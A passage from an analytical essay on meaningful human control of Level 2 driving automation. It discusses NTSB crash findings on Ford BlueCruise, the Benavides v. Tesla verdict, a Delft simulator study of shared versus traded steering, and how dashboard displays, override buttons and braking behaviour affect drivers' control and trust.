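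At night in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at almost 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. A camera above the steering column tracked the Ford driver's eyes. In the last five seconds before the crash, he glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. Between glances he looked at the central screen, where he would have seen navigation directions. The car travelled about 167 metres in those five seconds, and neither he nor the car braked or steered away.

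The car gave him no alert. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. The software therefore classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Earlier in the trip, the car had twice prompted him to put his hands on the wheel, and both times he had done so within two seconds. He could evidently respond quickly to prompts, but a Level 2 driver also has to respond without them.

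NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also named two contributing factors: the Ford's systems failed to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda was stopped in a traffic lane, possibly because its driver was drunk.

The NTSB inferred "overreliance" from the driver's dependence on the system and his failure to monitor it, so the term describes his behavior more than his beliefs. People also look at navigation screens for too long in ordinary cars, so we can't determine from a single crash how much his trust in BlueCruise contributed. Still, the automation made it possible for him to look at the road for less than half a second out of five seconds, which would be hard to do while steering by hand at that speed.

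The crash also shows why it isn't enough for a driver to accept responsibility. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it was worried about false alarms and sudden braking. Ford also told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect its emergency braking to react in conditions like these. In the owner's manual, Ford told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times but didn't specifically mention the 65 mph limit. So Ford knew about a dangerous weakness, while the driver was responsible for compensating for it, much as in the case Mecacci and Santoni de Sio described. We don't know whether this driver would have watched more closely if he had known about the limit, but he would have had a much better reason to.

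Mukherjee and colleagues cite a proposal by Rachum-Twaig and Perl that would address part of this problem. The law would treat such drivers as supervisors, whose liability would depend on whether the car had given them adequate alerts and information. The San Antonio driver could then argue that he had received neither.

The other crash, in Philadelphia, is weaker evidence about trust, because alcohol and speed could explain much of it without overreliance. A driver impaired by alcohol went through a 45 mph work zone at 72 mph and hit two stopped cars, killing their drivers. NTSB thought that cannabis might have worsened her impairment and that she was probably using her phone. NTSB (2026) said in its public statement that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. In the Philadelphia case it also cited misuse and criticised Ford for letting BlueCruise run so far above the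 speed limit. Prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported that the case had no trial date yet.

### The Benavides verdict

The NTSB doesn't decide who has to pay for a crash, but a jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The main facts come from 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a report by the website Electrek. In April 2019, a Tesla driver in Florida had Autopilot on and bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

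In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, of which about $43 million was compensatory damages and $200 million was punitive damages. The jury evidently thought the driver's lapse was only part of the explanation. Yet people often blame drivers of partly automated cars disproportionately, even when the system's limits left them little chance to respond, according to research that Suryana and colleagues cite.

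On appeal, Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo say that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla's position, reported in November, is that the driver's recklessness was to blame and that no defect caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association supports Tesla, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*).

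Both claims can be true, since a driver can be reckless partly because he misunderstands what his car will do. If the plaintiffs are right, the driver could not understand the system he was supervising, and the tracing condition had failed before he dropped his phone. Dividing the damages between him and Tesla can compensate the victims, but it doesn't mean either of them had both the understanding and the readiness to prevent the crash.

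The verdict may be overturned or reduced on appeal. Tesla and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw it out. If the court doesn't, the three states want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $129 million on the reported figures. That would make the award much smaller without changing the jury's finding that Tesla shared responsibility for the crash.

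## Feeling in control and being in control

Drivers decide whether to watch, wait or grab the wheel partly by how much control they feel they have. In the Delft interviews, drivers described that feeling, but nobody measured how they steered. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured both in a driving simulator in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. Their 24 participants felt more in control with the steering system that also did better on several measures of driving. But within each system, drivers who reacted more slowly to a failure tended to report feeling slightly more in control.

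### Two ways to share a steering wheel

With haptic shared control, the driver and the automation steer at the same time, and each senses the other's force through the wheel. If the automation starts to turn right and the driver wants to go straight, she feels the wheel pull and resists. The car follows the combined force. The automation keeps steering, so she has to keep correcting it for as long as the two steer differently.

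With traded control, the driver and the automation take turns steering. In this simulator, a driver took over by applying more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel, roughly what a 100-gram weight would exert if it hung from the rim of an ordinary steering wheel. The automation then disengaged completely. Once the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second, the automation gradually took the steering back.

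Researchers have debated traded and shared control for years. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink developed their views through a decade of classroom debates, and Abbink also worked on the simulator study. A common worry about traded control is that drivers have nothing to do until something goes wrong. Shared control keeps their hands busy, but they may have to work against the car.

George and colleagues deliberately built simple versions of traded and shared control. The traded version gave no warnings or takeover requests, and the shared version didn't adapt to the driver. The results therefore compare only these two designs, and a traded system that announced its handovers might do much better.

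### The experiment

Participants wore a virtual reality headset and drove on a two-lane rural road at a fixed 50 km/h. They could steer but had no pedals. Nine slower vehicles travelled in their direction, so they had to keep pulling out to overtake, and five vehicles came the other way. Each trial covered about 1.4 km and lasted about 103 seconds.

After some practice, each participant drove one trial by hand, then four with each kind of automation in random order. The automation followed a path that the researchers had recorded, which cut across a motorcyclist in every trial, as if the car had failed to detect him. The car gave no warning and would hit him unless the driver intervened. The researchers varied the motorcyclist's position so that participants couldn't learn where to expect him.

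But the researchers had told participants that the automation might detect objects wrongly and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely. It then failed in all eight automated trials, whereas a Tesla owner may drive for weeks without a comparable failure. The study therefore tests how alert people cope with a silent failure and provides much less evidence about drivers who have stopped watching.

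The participants were students and researchers at Delft, aged 23 to 36, and many had little experience of automated cars. George and colleagues treat their findings as preliminary evidence for a way of measuring meaningful human control, and don't claim they apply to drivers in general.

### Four properties and seven questions

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to use directly in a questionnaire. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed a more practical set of four properties for systems under such control, and George and colleagues wrote questions for three of them. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 10 after each automated trial.

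| Property | What it requires | What participants rated |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral operational design domain | Somebody has clearly defined the conditions in which the system may operate, including the moral ones, and something keeps it within them. | Nothing |
| 2. Shared representations | Human and automation have compatible pictures of each other, the surroundings and those conditions. | Whether the car understood them, whether they understood the car, and whether they worked together towards the same goal |
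| 3. Ability and authority | Humans can control what the automation brings about, and have the authority to do so. | Whether they had sufficient control |
| 4. Link to a responsible human | At least one person connected to the system's actions is aware of being responsible for them. | Whether they felt responsible for the driving task |

The researchers left out the first property because both kinds of automation operated under identical conditions. They added one question about safety and one about trust, for a total of seven.

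The questions cover only part of each property. A driver can rate her control highly without noticing a motorcyclist, although noticing him is part of her ability to control the car. For the fourth property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues distinguish a person's awareness of her responsibility from other people's ability to trace responsibility back to her. Her rating can measure this awareness, but not whether it would be fair to blame her.

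### How the drivers steered

The table compares shared control with traded control. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results vary. The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two systems had the same effect. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

| Measure | Under shared control | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
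| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 | < 0.001 |
| Driver's maximum steering torque | Lower | 0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Smallest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Time in the opposite lane | Shorter | 0.46 | < 0.001 |
| Steering conflict | No clear difference | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Steering reversals per second | No clear difference | 0.00 | 0.99 |
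| Jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) | No clear difference | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Deviation from the automation's path | No clear difference | 0.10 | 0.48 |

George and colleagues had predicted the first four differences. They conclude that shared control keeps drivers more engaged and reduces the need for forceful corrections. The torque result supports the second conclusion well, because they measured torque the same way for both systems. The other three results are harder to interpret.

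An appendix to Suryana's dissertation, which contains an earlier version of the study, explains how the researchers measured reaction time. In both modes, the clock started when the automation's steering force began to change quickly. It stopped under shared control when driver and automation first pushed in opposite directions, and under traded control when the automation's authority had fallen below a set level. The driver's push causes that fall, but only after the software processes it, so the clock may have stopped a little later than under shared control for the same hand movement. Some of the difference in reaction time could therefore come from the definitions. A fairer comparison would stop both clocks at the same event, such as the driver's first push of a given strength against the automation's turn.

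The takeover count has a similar problem. Under shared control, every new moment of opposing force counted as a takeover. Under traded control, a driver who had taken over kept control until she had relaxed for more than a second, so several pushes in quick succession counted once. Shared control was therefore likely to produce a higher count even if people steered in much the same way under both.

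Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if they kept moving as they were. In many trials, the car and motorcyclist were never on a collision course, so the value was infinite, and the researchers replaced it with a very high finite one. The difference is also only just significant at the conventional threshold. It was not significant in Suryana's earlier version, which used a stricter threshold because it tested several hypotheses at once.

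Shared control probably made these failures easier to handle, though how much easier is uncertain. The torque result is solid, and the other results are weaker but in the same direction.

### How the drivers felt

Participants also preferred shared control on most ratings. The differences below are in points on the ten-point scale and come from Suryana's version of the study.

| Rating | Shared control higher by | *p* |
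|---|---|---|
| I felt safe | 1.17 | < 0.001 |
| I had sufficient control | 1.03 | < 0.001 |
| I understood the car | 0.85 | < 0.001 |
| We worked together | 0.79 | 0.004 |
| I trusted the car | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| The car understood me | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| I felt responsible | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The statistical model adjusted for how the driver had steered in each trial, so it estimates how the ratings would differ if reaction times, takeovers and other steering behaviour had been the same. Since the system itself affects this behaviour, the raw differences between the average ratings could be larger or smaller. The researchers had made no predictions about the ratings, so they treat this comparison as exploratory.

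In *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control*, a simulator study with 30 participants, people described good and bad moments in writing after the last trial. ID17, ID58 and ID172 (the labels are random) felt in control when they could easily override the car or always had access to the steering. ID106 and ID203 felt that control was being taken away when the wheel pushed against what they wanted, which happened under both traded and shared control. Several people mentioned the effort of readjusting after an abrupt takeover. This is a known difficulty with traded control, and the paper cites earlier findings that drivers need time to stabilise the car when control returns to them all at once.

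The answers help explain the ratings, but they don't show how common each experience was. Sorting the answers also took some judgement. Two researchers independently checked 57 factors that might have affected people's perceptions, agreed on 38, and settled the rest by discussion.

### Steering conflict and feeling understood

George and colleagues tested 15 predicted links between what drivers did and how they rated the trial. Only one turned out as predicted. The more steering conflict there was, the less drivers felt the car had understood them.

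The researchers calculated conflict by multiplying the driver's torque by the automation's and reversing the sign:

Conflict = −(driver's torque × automation's torque)

Suppose leftward torque is positive. If the driver pushes left with 1.5 newton metres while the automation pushes right with 2, conflict is −(1.5 × −2) = 3. If both push left, the result is negative and there is no conflict. The researchers ignored torques below 0.2 newton metres and averaged conflict over the whole trial.

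Trials with more conflict scored lower for "the car understood me" (slope −0.34, *p* = 0.001). If the researchers standardised conflict as they did when they compared the two systems, a trial with one standard deviation more conflict scored about a third of a point lower. The effect is small but fairly convincing, because they had predicted it and it also passes the dissertation's stricter threshold. It also fits the written answers, in which ID264 felt less understood when the wheel resisted strongly and ID17 took low resistance as a sign of understanding.

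However, the car followed the same kind of recorded path whatever the driver did. George and colleagues point out that low conflict can create a feeling of being understood without any real adaptation. This is a problem for using the rating as evidence of tracking, because a car that happened to take the driver's preferred line would get a good score even if it would have taken the same line had the driver wanted a different one.

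Low conflict is not always good either. The automation steered towards a motorcyclist in every trial, so under shared control the driver had to push against it to avoid him. A driver who let the wheel turn without resisting would have hit him, and no conflict would have been recorded during the failure.

Under shared control, conflict also went with a stronger feeling of sufficient control (slope 0.39). This result was exploratory and may be due to chance. But it makes some sense that a driver who overpowers the car's steering would feel in control of a car that doesn't understand her. If so, "control" and "understanding" shouldn't be added into one score for meaningful human control.

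### Slower reactions and a stronger feeling of control

Drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. The slope was 0.24, or about a quarter of a point for each standard deviation increase in reaction time, on the same assumption about the scale.

They first consider complacency, since a driver who feels in control may relax and react late. They think their own data contradict this, because shared control produced stronger feelings of control and faster reactions. But that result compares the two systems, while the slope of 0.24 describes differences between trials with the *same* system. Shared control could make everyone faster and more confident even if the most confident drivers within each system were the slowest. So complacency remains possible, although it seems less likely when the car fails every two minutes.

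Their preferred explanation is that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which feels more like being in control. This is plausible, but the study gives it little support. If large corrections created the feeling, higher maximum steering torque should have gone with higher ratings of control, but the two were almost unrelated (slope = 0.04, *p* = 0.67). This test is rough, since the hardest push in a trial may have come at a different moment from the failure.

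A simpler explanation may be better. Some failures were probably easier to deal with than others, because the motorcyclist was further away or the road was straighter. A driver can wait before she steers in an easy case and still feel in control, while in a hard one she has to react at once and may feel that she only just managed.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could mislead. Suppose a driver meets two easy failures and two hard ones:

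| Failure | Reaction time | Rating for control |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.4 seconds | 8 |
| Easy | 1.6 seconds | 7 |
| Hard | 0.6 seconds | 6 |
| Hard | 0.8 seconds | 5 |

The quicker reaction goes with more felt control among both the easy failures and the hard ones, but when all four failures are combined, slower reactions appear to go with more felt control.

The researchers' model included the smallest time to collision, which should partly reflect how hard a failure was to handle. But many of those values were originally infinite, and the measure also depends on how quickly the driver reacted, so it can't cleanly separate a difficult situation from a slow response.

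The different definitions of reaction time are less of a problem here than in the comparison of the two systems. The model included a separate average rating for each system, so a fixed delay in one system's timing wouldn't create the slope. When the researchers analysed the systems separately, the slopes were positive but not statistically significant (0.16 for shared control and 0.19 for traded control).

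The combined result isn't very secure either. The dissertation gives its stricter significance threshold as 0.025 in the text but 0.001 in the results table, and the result's *p*-value of 0.014 is below the first but above the second. The two measures also cover different events, since reaction time comes from a single failure, while the rating covers a drive of almost two minutes with several overtakes.

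The safer conclusion is therefore that a high rating for control didn't identify the drivers who reacted fastest, not that feeling in control makes drivers slow. Researchers could learn more by giving every driver the same time to avoid the motorcyclist, then stopping the simulation and asking about control straight after the failure.

### Safety, trust and time in the opposite lane

Drivers reported feeling safer in trials where they spent more time in the opposite lane (a slope of 0.22), even though that lane carried the oncoming traffic. Staying out longer also meant not cutting in on the vehicle they had just passed, and cutting in was the danger the researchers had built into the experiment. Participant ID229 complained that the car had returned to its lane too early and nearly caused a crash.

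The link between time in the opposite lane and feeling safe doesn't hold across the two systems, because drivers spent longer in that lane under traded control yet felt less safe with it. Time in that lane is at best a clue to what reassured people in this scenario.

Trust also rose with time in the opposite lane (0.24). In separate analyses of the two systems, the slope was 0.32 under shared control and practically zero under traded control, and neither was significant. Participants felt less safe when the car's movements were jerkier, but this effect appeared only under traded control. The simulator didn't move, so participants could see the jerks but couldn't feel them as they would in a car.

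All these links come from a set of 189 slopes, which relate nine measures of behaviour to seven ratings, for both systems together and for each separately. Sixteen of the slopes have a *p*-value below 0.05. If there were no real links, chance alone would produce about nine. The tests overlap, so this comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that a good share of the sixteen could be noise. George and colleagues chose not to correct for the number of tests because they didn't want to miss anything worth following up.

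Each rating also comes from a single question, and people may mean different things by "trust". Perceived risk may also have been low because nobody can get hurt in a simulator and somebody else was controlling the speed. If drivers had had pedals, they could have braked and pulled in behind the motorcyclist, and time in the opposite lane might then have been unrelated to how safe they felt.

### The sense of agency

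In psychology, the sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action. George and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2012 study by Berberian and colleagues, as evidence that this feeling tends to weaken as automation increases.

The feeling of control can weaken even when the automation is helping. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) describes research in which a little computer assistance supported people's sense of agency, but a lot of assistance reduced it, even though it helped them reach their goals. A driver whose car parks itself perfectly might feel less in control than one who parks badly by herself.

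Having more control also doesn't always make people feel more in control. In *ShareYourReality* (2024), participants shared control of a virtual body. Their sense of agency rose when their share went from 25 to 50 percent, then fell when it went from 50 to 75 percent. They also felt more agency when they had a set target than when they could move as they liked. Controlling a virtual body is very different from driving a car, but the second result fits what the simulator drivers wrote about mismatched intentions. People may not notice or mind that some of the movement isn't theirs when both sides have the same goal.

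*Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier experiments that people's feeling of control depends on whether a system's actions are well timed, predictable and in line with what they want. George and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Wen and colleagues in which drivers kept their sense of agency when the automation's behaviour matched their intentions.

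On a good trip, an automated car almost always does what the driver wants, so she can feel fully in control without finding out whether she could stop it from doing something she didn't want.

### Felt responsibility

The sense of agency also seems to affect whether people accept responsibility. George and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Moretto and colleagues to argue that people who feel they didn't cause an action are less likely to accept moral responsibility for its outcome. If this carried over to cars, drivers should have felt less responsible under traded control, where they felt less in control.

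Responsibility ratings were fairly high under both systems and differed by only 0.28 points. The researchers think participants accepted responsibility because they had been told about it beforehand. This is plausible, but everyone received the same instruction, so the experiment can't show its effect. The repeated failures may have mattered just as much, because it is hard to forget that you are in charge when the car repeatedly heads toward motorcyclists.

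The written answers suggest that the situation also affected how responsible participants felt. ID430 felt more responsible while overtaking, ID278 felt less responsible on a dull straight road, and ID203 felt more responsible because the system was new and hard to trust. In a proposition accompanying his dissertation, Suryana claims that the only way to keep people feeling responsible during automated driving is to make sure they always see the situation as potentially hazardous. "Only" seems too strong, because participants also gave moral and legal accountability as a reason for feeling responsible, and ID172 reported knowing who was responsible even when not actively steering.

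Drivers could feel less responsible for opposite reasons. ID90 felt less responsible under traded control because the wheel could be left to turn by itself, while ID17 felt that way under shared control because it seemed to force certain moves. Whether ID17 really was less responsible depends on how hard it would have been to overpower the wheel at that moment, which ID17's rating doesn't measure.

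## Vehicle behaviour and interfaces that affect both control and trust

A carmaker can win a driver's trust by making the car drive better, making it easier to correct, or changing the information on its displays. Better driving and easier correction usually also give the driver more control. The displayed information does so only if it is true and arrives early enough to act on.

The table below sorts the main design choices by their probable effect. The sorting is partly a judgement, because researchers have tested few of these designs and no study has compared them all.

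| Probable effect | Design | Tested or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| **More control and more trust** | The driver confirms each lane change | Only proposed, with one driver's account in support |
| | Steering feedback that yields to the driver | Tested in part, in a simulator with 24 people |
| | An override that takes little effort | Only proposed, with several drivers' accounts in support |
| | Driving style that adapts to the driver within limits | Only proposed |
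| **More trust alone** | A status display that stays reassuring when detection is poor | Accuracy tested on the road, effect on trust untested |
| | Explanations of why the car braked | Tested in virtual reality, but only speech against text |
| | Optional buttons with limited or confusing effects | Tried in virtual reality, without a proper comparison |
| | Smoother driving with no better detection | Tested only as an exploratory link in a simulator |
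| **More control, less comfort** | A display that reports every lapse in detection | Only proposed |
| | Steering that resists a dangerous lane change | Only proposed, with one driver's account in support |

### Confirming a lane change

In this design the car suggests a lane change and waits for the driver to approve it. She learns what the car plans to do and can refuse, so her reasons affect the manoeuvre before it starts.

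R010, one of the Tesla drivers interviewed at Delft, drove through a difficult stretch by hand because the car often picked the wrong lane. Later R010 let the car suggest lane changes, confirmed them, and called it "the smoothest trip I've ever taken". Suryana and colleagues credit the transparency of this arrangement. But R010 also said they had already "gained some confidence in the lane changing", so trust may have been a cause of using the feature as much as a result of it.

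Asking the driver to confirm a lane change adds control only if the driver checks the road before approving. R035 told the interviewers, "I don't want to be bothered with changing lanes", and would probably approve every request or look for a way to turn the requests off. Approving out of habit would make R035 easier to blame for a crash but wouldn't make a crash less likely. Researchers could test this in a simulator by having the car suggest some unsafe lane changes and counting how many drivers approve them.

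### Showing what the car perceives and intends

A display can show what the car plans to do or what it has detected. The driver can check a plan fairly easily, because a few seconds later the car either carries it out or doesn't. She can't check detection this way, so if the dashboard shows two solid lane lines, she has to assume that the car's camera has detected them.

*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of display in 13 Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda models. The cars had lane keeping assist, which helps steer the car within its lane, and a dashboard status that showed whether the system had detected the lane markings. The 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of recordings come from a collection of deliberately difficult driving. For each second, the researchers compared the dashboard status with the lane-line confidence of a separate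 windscreen camera system and with how hard the driver steered in the next three seconds.

Nobody had recorded whether the markings were perceivable, so the researchers used a latent-class model, a method from medicine for judging several imperfect tests when no perfect one exists. The model assumes that the markings in each second were either perceivable or degraded, and that the three signals' errors are independent. It then finds the error rates that best fit how often the signals agree.

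The model estimated that markings were degraded in 13 percent of seconds. The status showed "not detected" in only 47 percent of those, and correctly showed "detected" in 84 percent of the others. For 1,000 seconds of similar driving, these rates give the following counts:

| | Markings degraded | Markings perceivable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status shows "not detected"** | 61 | 139 | 200 |
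| **Status shows "detected"** | 69 | 731 | 800 |
| **Total** | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

A driver who believed the "detected" status would be right a little over 90 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 87 percent she would achieve with no display by always assuming that the markings were perceivable. About 70 percent of the "not detected" reports are false alarms, so drivers would have some reason to learn to ignore them.

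Honda's status reported 79 percent of the degraded seconds, compared with 46 percent for Toyota's and 44 percent for Hyundai's, and it gave very few false alarms. The Honda data come from a single model and are little guide to the brand as a whole, but they suggest that more complete reporting is possible. Toyota's status showed "not detected" less often on faded markings (21 percent of seconds) than on clear ones (31 percent).

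Yang and colleagues also examined periods when the status stayed at "detected" while the separate camera's confidence was low. In half of the low-confidence stretches that lasted at least two seconds, the status never changed. Usually the driver was already steering, often through a sharp turn. But for about 48 seconds per hour of driving, the driver was applying little force to the wheel during these mismatches. In those cases, the car's position in the lane varied about 60 percent more over the next three seconds than when both the status and the camera indicated that the lane was visible, after adjustment for speed, bends and vehicle model.

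One weakness of these results is that the cars' own perception data are secret, so the 47 percent mostly measures agreement with the separate camera. A direct count, without the model, gives almost the same figure, with the status showing "not detected" in 45 percent of the seconds when the separate camera's confidence was low. In some of the other seconds, the car's own camera may have picked up lines that the separate one missed, making "detected" correct. This could easily happen in sharp turns, which account for more than half of these disagreements.

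The second is that the researchers measured the car's position with the same separate camera, whose readings get noisier when its confidence is low. They reply that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, when readings are most reliable. But they selected those seconds, too, because the camera's confidence was low, so some of the extra movement may be measurement error.

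So we don't know how often the status contradicted what the car itself had detected. But it often differed from an independent view of the same road, which is enough reason for a driver not to treat it as permission to look away. Nobody asked these drivers whether they looked at the status or trusted it, so its effect on trust is also unknown.

### Explaining why the car braked

Some designers want the car to explain its actions as well as display them. *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti's master's thesis at Delft, describes an experiment in which 36 people each took three virtual-reality rides in a simulated fully automated (Level 5) car. On the first ride they could only watch, and on the second they had two buttons for influencing the car. On the third they kept the buttons and also received explanations, such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead." Half of them heard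 the explanations and half read them.

Trust was 0.25 points higher with speech than with text on a seven-point scale, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.88, so trust could be higher with text. People who heard the explanations pressed the buttons about once more on average than people who read them, but this difference could also easily be due to chance. With 18 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

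Avgousti's study can't show whether explanations raise trust, because it measured trust in the car only after the third ride. Thirty-two of the 36 participants ranked that ride as the most comfortable, but everyone took it last, when they were used to the car. Participants who spoke well of the explanations reported more trust than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the published averages don't match the published test result.

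According to an earlier finding that Avgousti cites, messages that gave only a reason ("Obstacle ahead") produced the most trust, while messages that gave both the action and the reason did the most for safety. If so, a carmaker that chose its wording by trust ratings would pick the less safe version.

Explanations also depend on what the car detects. R078's Tesla sometimes braked for oncoming vehicles that it wrongly placed in its own lane, and an explanation would have contained the same mistake. It could still be useful, because a driver who hears "Obstacle ahead" and sees a clear lane knows what has gone wrong and can override the braking. When the car fails without detecting a problem, it has nothing to explain, and a driver who has learned to expect explanations may assume that all is well.

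### Buttons that raise trust

One of Avgousti's two buttons, "Inform", signalled the car to be more careful, and it slowed down for a few seconds. The other, "Intervene", made a moving car stop or a stopping car carry on.

The seventeen participants who spoke well of the buttons gave the car an average trust score of 5.03 out of 7, against 4.35 for everyone else (*p* = 0.047). Avgousti concludes that even minimal, optional controls can foster trust. But every participant had the buttons when they rated the car, so the result compares people who liked the buttons with people who didn't. People who already trust automated cars may like most things about them, including the buttons, and participants who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with automation did report more trust. The *p*-value is also only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and none of the thesis's other five main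 tests fell below it.

More importantly, the "Intervene" button could take effective control away from people. If the car had detected a blocked road and was about to stop, pressing the button made it ignore the obstacle. A frightened passenger who pressed it to stop the car just after it had begun to brake would have cancelled the braking. To use the button safely, passengers had to know what the car was already doing.

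One participant said that the option to intervene "gave me peace of mind, even though I hardly used it". That participant can't have learned much about whether the buttons worked, and others were unsure whether pressing one would change anything. Twelve participants preferred the first ride, with no buttons or explanations, to the second. One of them said that having control without explanations felt like an obligation to intervene.

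A passenger in a Level 5 car has no duty to supervise it, so a button that mostly reassures may do little harm. A Level 2 driver has to prevent crashes, so a button that made her feel secure without helping her prevent them would be dangerous. A good test would give some people a working button and others a dummy, then compare their trust and their collisions. If the dummy raised trust just as much, that trust would depend little on actual control.

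### Yielding steering and easy overrides

The steering wheel can also signal what the car is about to do without drivers having to look away from the road. In the simulator study by George and colleagues, two participants (ID58 and ID61) said light forces on the wheel helped them understand the car, while another (ID172) found strong forces intrusive. The researchers recommend subtle corrections and overrides that take little effort.

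Drivers can feel understood by a car that never adapts to them if there is little conflict between its steering and theirs. A manufacturer could therefore improve its ratings just by reducing the wheel's resistance. The simulator study compared two complete systems without varying the wheel's resistance separately, so it can't show how much resistance is best.

The automation was also at fault in every trial, so yielding to the driver was always right, but on real roads the driver is sometimes wrong. When R087 tried to change lanes on the trip to Mississippi, a soft wheel would have let R087 steer towards the other vehicle. A sensible compromise might be a wheel that yields easily unless the car detects something alongside, although a false detection would then make it resist when it should yield.

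Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, describe "cooperative steering", in which lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane. At the time of their study, Ford and Nissan systems worked this way, but Tesla and General Motors systems did not. Cooperative steering should suit a driver like R041, who wanted more room beside parked cars and could have nudged the car over without turning off lane centring.

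Overrides can also be too easy. If a light touch on the wheel switches the automation off, a driver reaching for her sunglasses could disengage it by accident, and for a moment nobody would be steering. That is a good reason to follow another of George and colleagues' recommendations, that drivers should always be able to tell who has authority over the car. The handover also needs care. ID61 thought an immediate handover showed that the car had understood, but also complained about the effort of readjusting after abrupt takeovers.

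### Smoother, more human and more personal driving

Some Tesla drivers said they would feel safer if the car drove more like a person. One, R050, wanted it to accelerate with the flow of traffic. Suryana and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers were more comfortable with systems that imitated human driving. They also cite a 2018 study by Koglbauer and colleagues in which adapting emergency braking to snowy roads improved perceived safety and trust. This change can serve control as well as trust, because drivers have good reason to want the car to allow for a slippery road.

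The benefit of smoothness alone is more doubtful. Drivers in the simulator tended to feel less safe when the car moved jerkily, but a sudden lurch towards a barrier can alert a driver to a mistake sooner than a gentle drift would. Imitating human drivers would also mean copying some of their bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs.

People drive differently, so a car could also adapt to its user. Avgousti suggests adjustable driving styles or safety margins, similar to the distance setting on adaptive cruise control, but didn't test them. In a study cited by Suryana and colleagues, aggressive drivers in cautious cars felt safer than cautious drivers in aggressive cars. A cautious default is probably better, since too much caution seems to make drivers somewhat impatient, while too little makes them feel unsafe.

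Personal settings need limits because the driver isn't the only person whose reasons matter. A recall removed Tesla's rolling-stop setting, even though it probably suited the drivers who chose it. Suryana's dissertation proposes a supervisory layer that evaluates the paths planned by a car's existing software and adjusts its behaviour. Such a layer could let a driver choose a brisker style only while the car left cyclists and other road users an acceptable margin, though nobody has tested that combination with real drivers.

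### Three designs for a late stop

Suppose an automated car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h. The driver would brake gently, at 2 m/s², starting about 48 metres before the line, but the car starts at 24 metres and brakes twice as hard. It stops in time, but for the 1.7 seconds between those two points, she can't tell whether it will brake late or has missed the sign.

If she waits until the 24-metre point to see whether the car brakes and then takes a second to react, she has about 10 metres left. She would need to brake at about 9.5 m/s², close to the limit for an ordinary car on a dry road. So the late braking makes the car harder to supervise even if it never misses a sign.

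The table gives the likely effects of three possible solutions. They are predictions, since nobody has compared these designs.

| Design | Tracking | Tracing | Felt safety | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The display shows a stop sign when the car detects one | No better, because the car still brakes late | Stronger if the display is accurate, weaker if it isn't | Higher in both cases | Higher in both cases |
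| The driver can brake and resume the automation with little effort | No better for the car alone, better for driver and car together | Stronger while she is watching | Probably higher | Uncertain |
| The car starts braking at 48 metres | Better | Stronger at first, but may weaken over time | Higher | Higher |

An accurate display would show her by the 48-metre point whether she needed to brake. If the symbol came from a stored map instead of the camera, it could appear even when the car hadn't detected the sign. She would then wait for the car to stop when it wasn't going to, and be worse off than with no display.

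The easy override relies on the driver watching every stop sign. R087 felt safe in this situation, but R010 braked by hand elsewhere and lost trust in the car, so trust might rise or fall. Designers need not worry about this, because a driver who doubts the car at stop signs and can easily correct it is in a fairly good position.

Earlier braking looks best because it gives the driver what she wants and makes a failure easier to spot. If the car hasn't started slowing 48 metres before the stop, she can take a second to react and still stop by braking at about 2.8 m/s². But after months of perfect stops, she may no longer be checking when the car misses a sign behind a branch. Braking earlier doesn't solve this, so she might still need attention alerts.

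### Calibrated trust and unreliable cars

Suryana and colleagues hope their results will help developers build cars that are under meaningful human control and that people perceive as safe and trustworthy. A good objection is that designers should try to calibrate trust rather than raise it, even if people then trust the car less.

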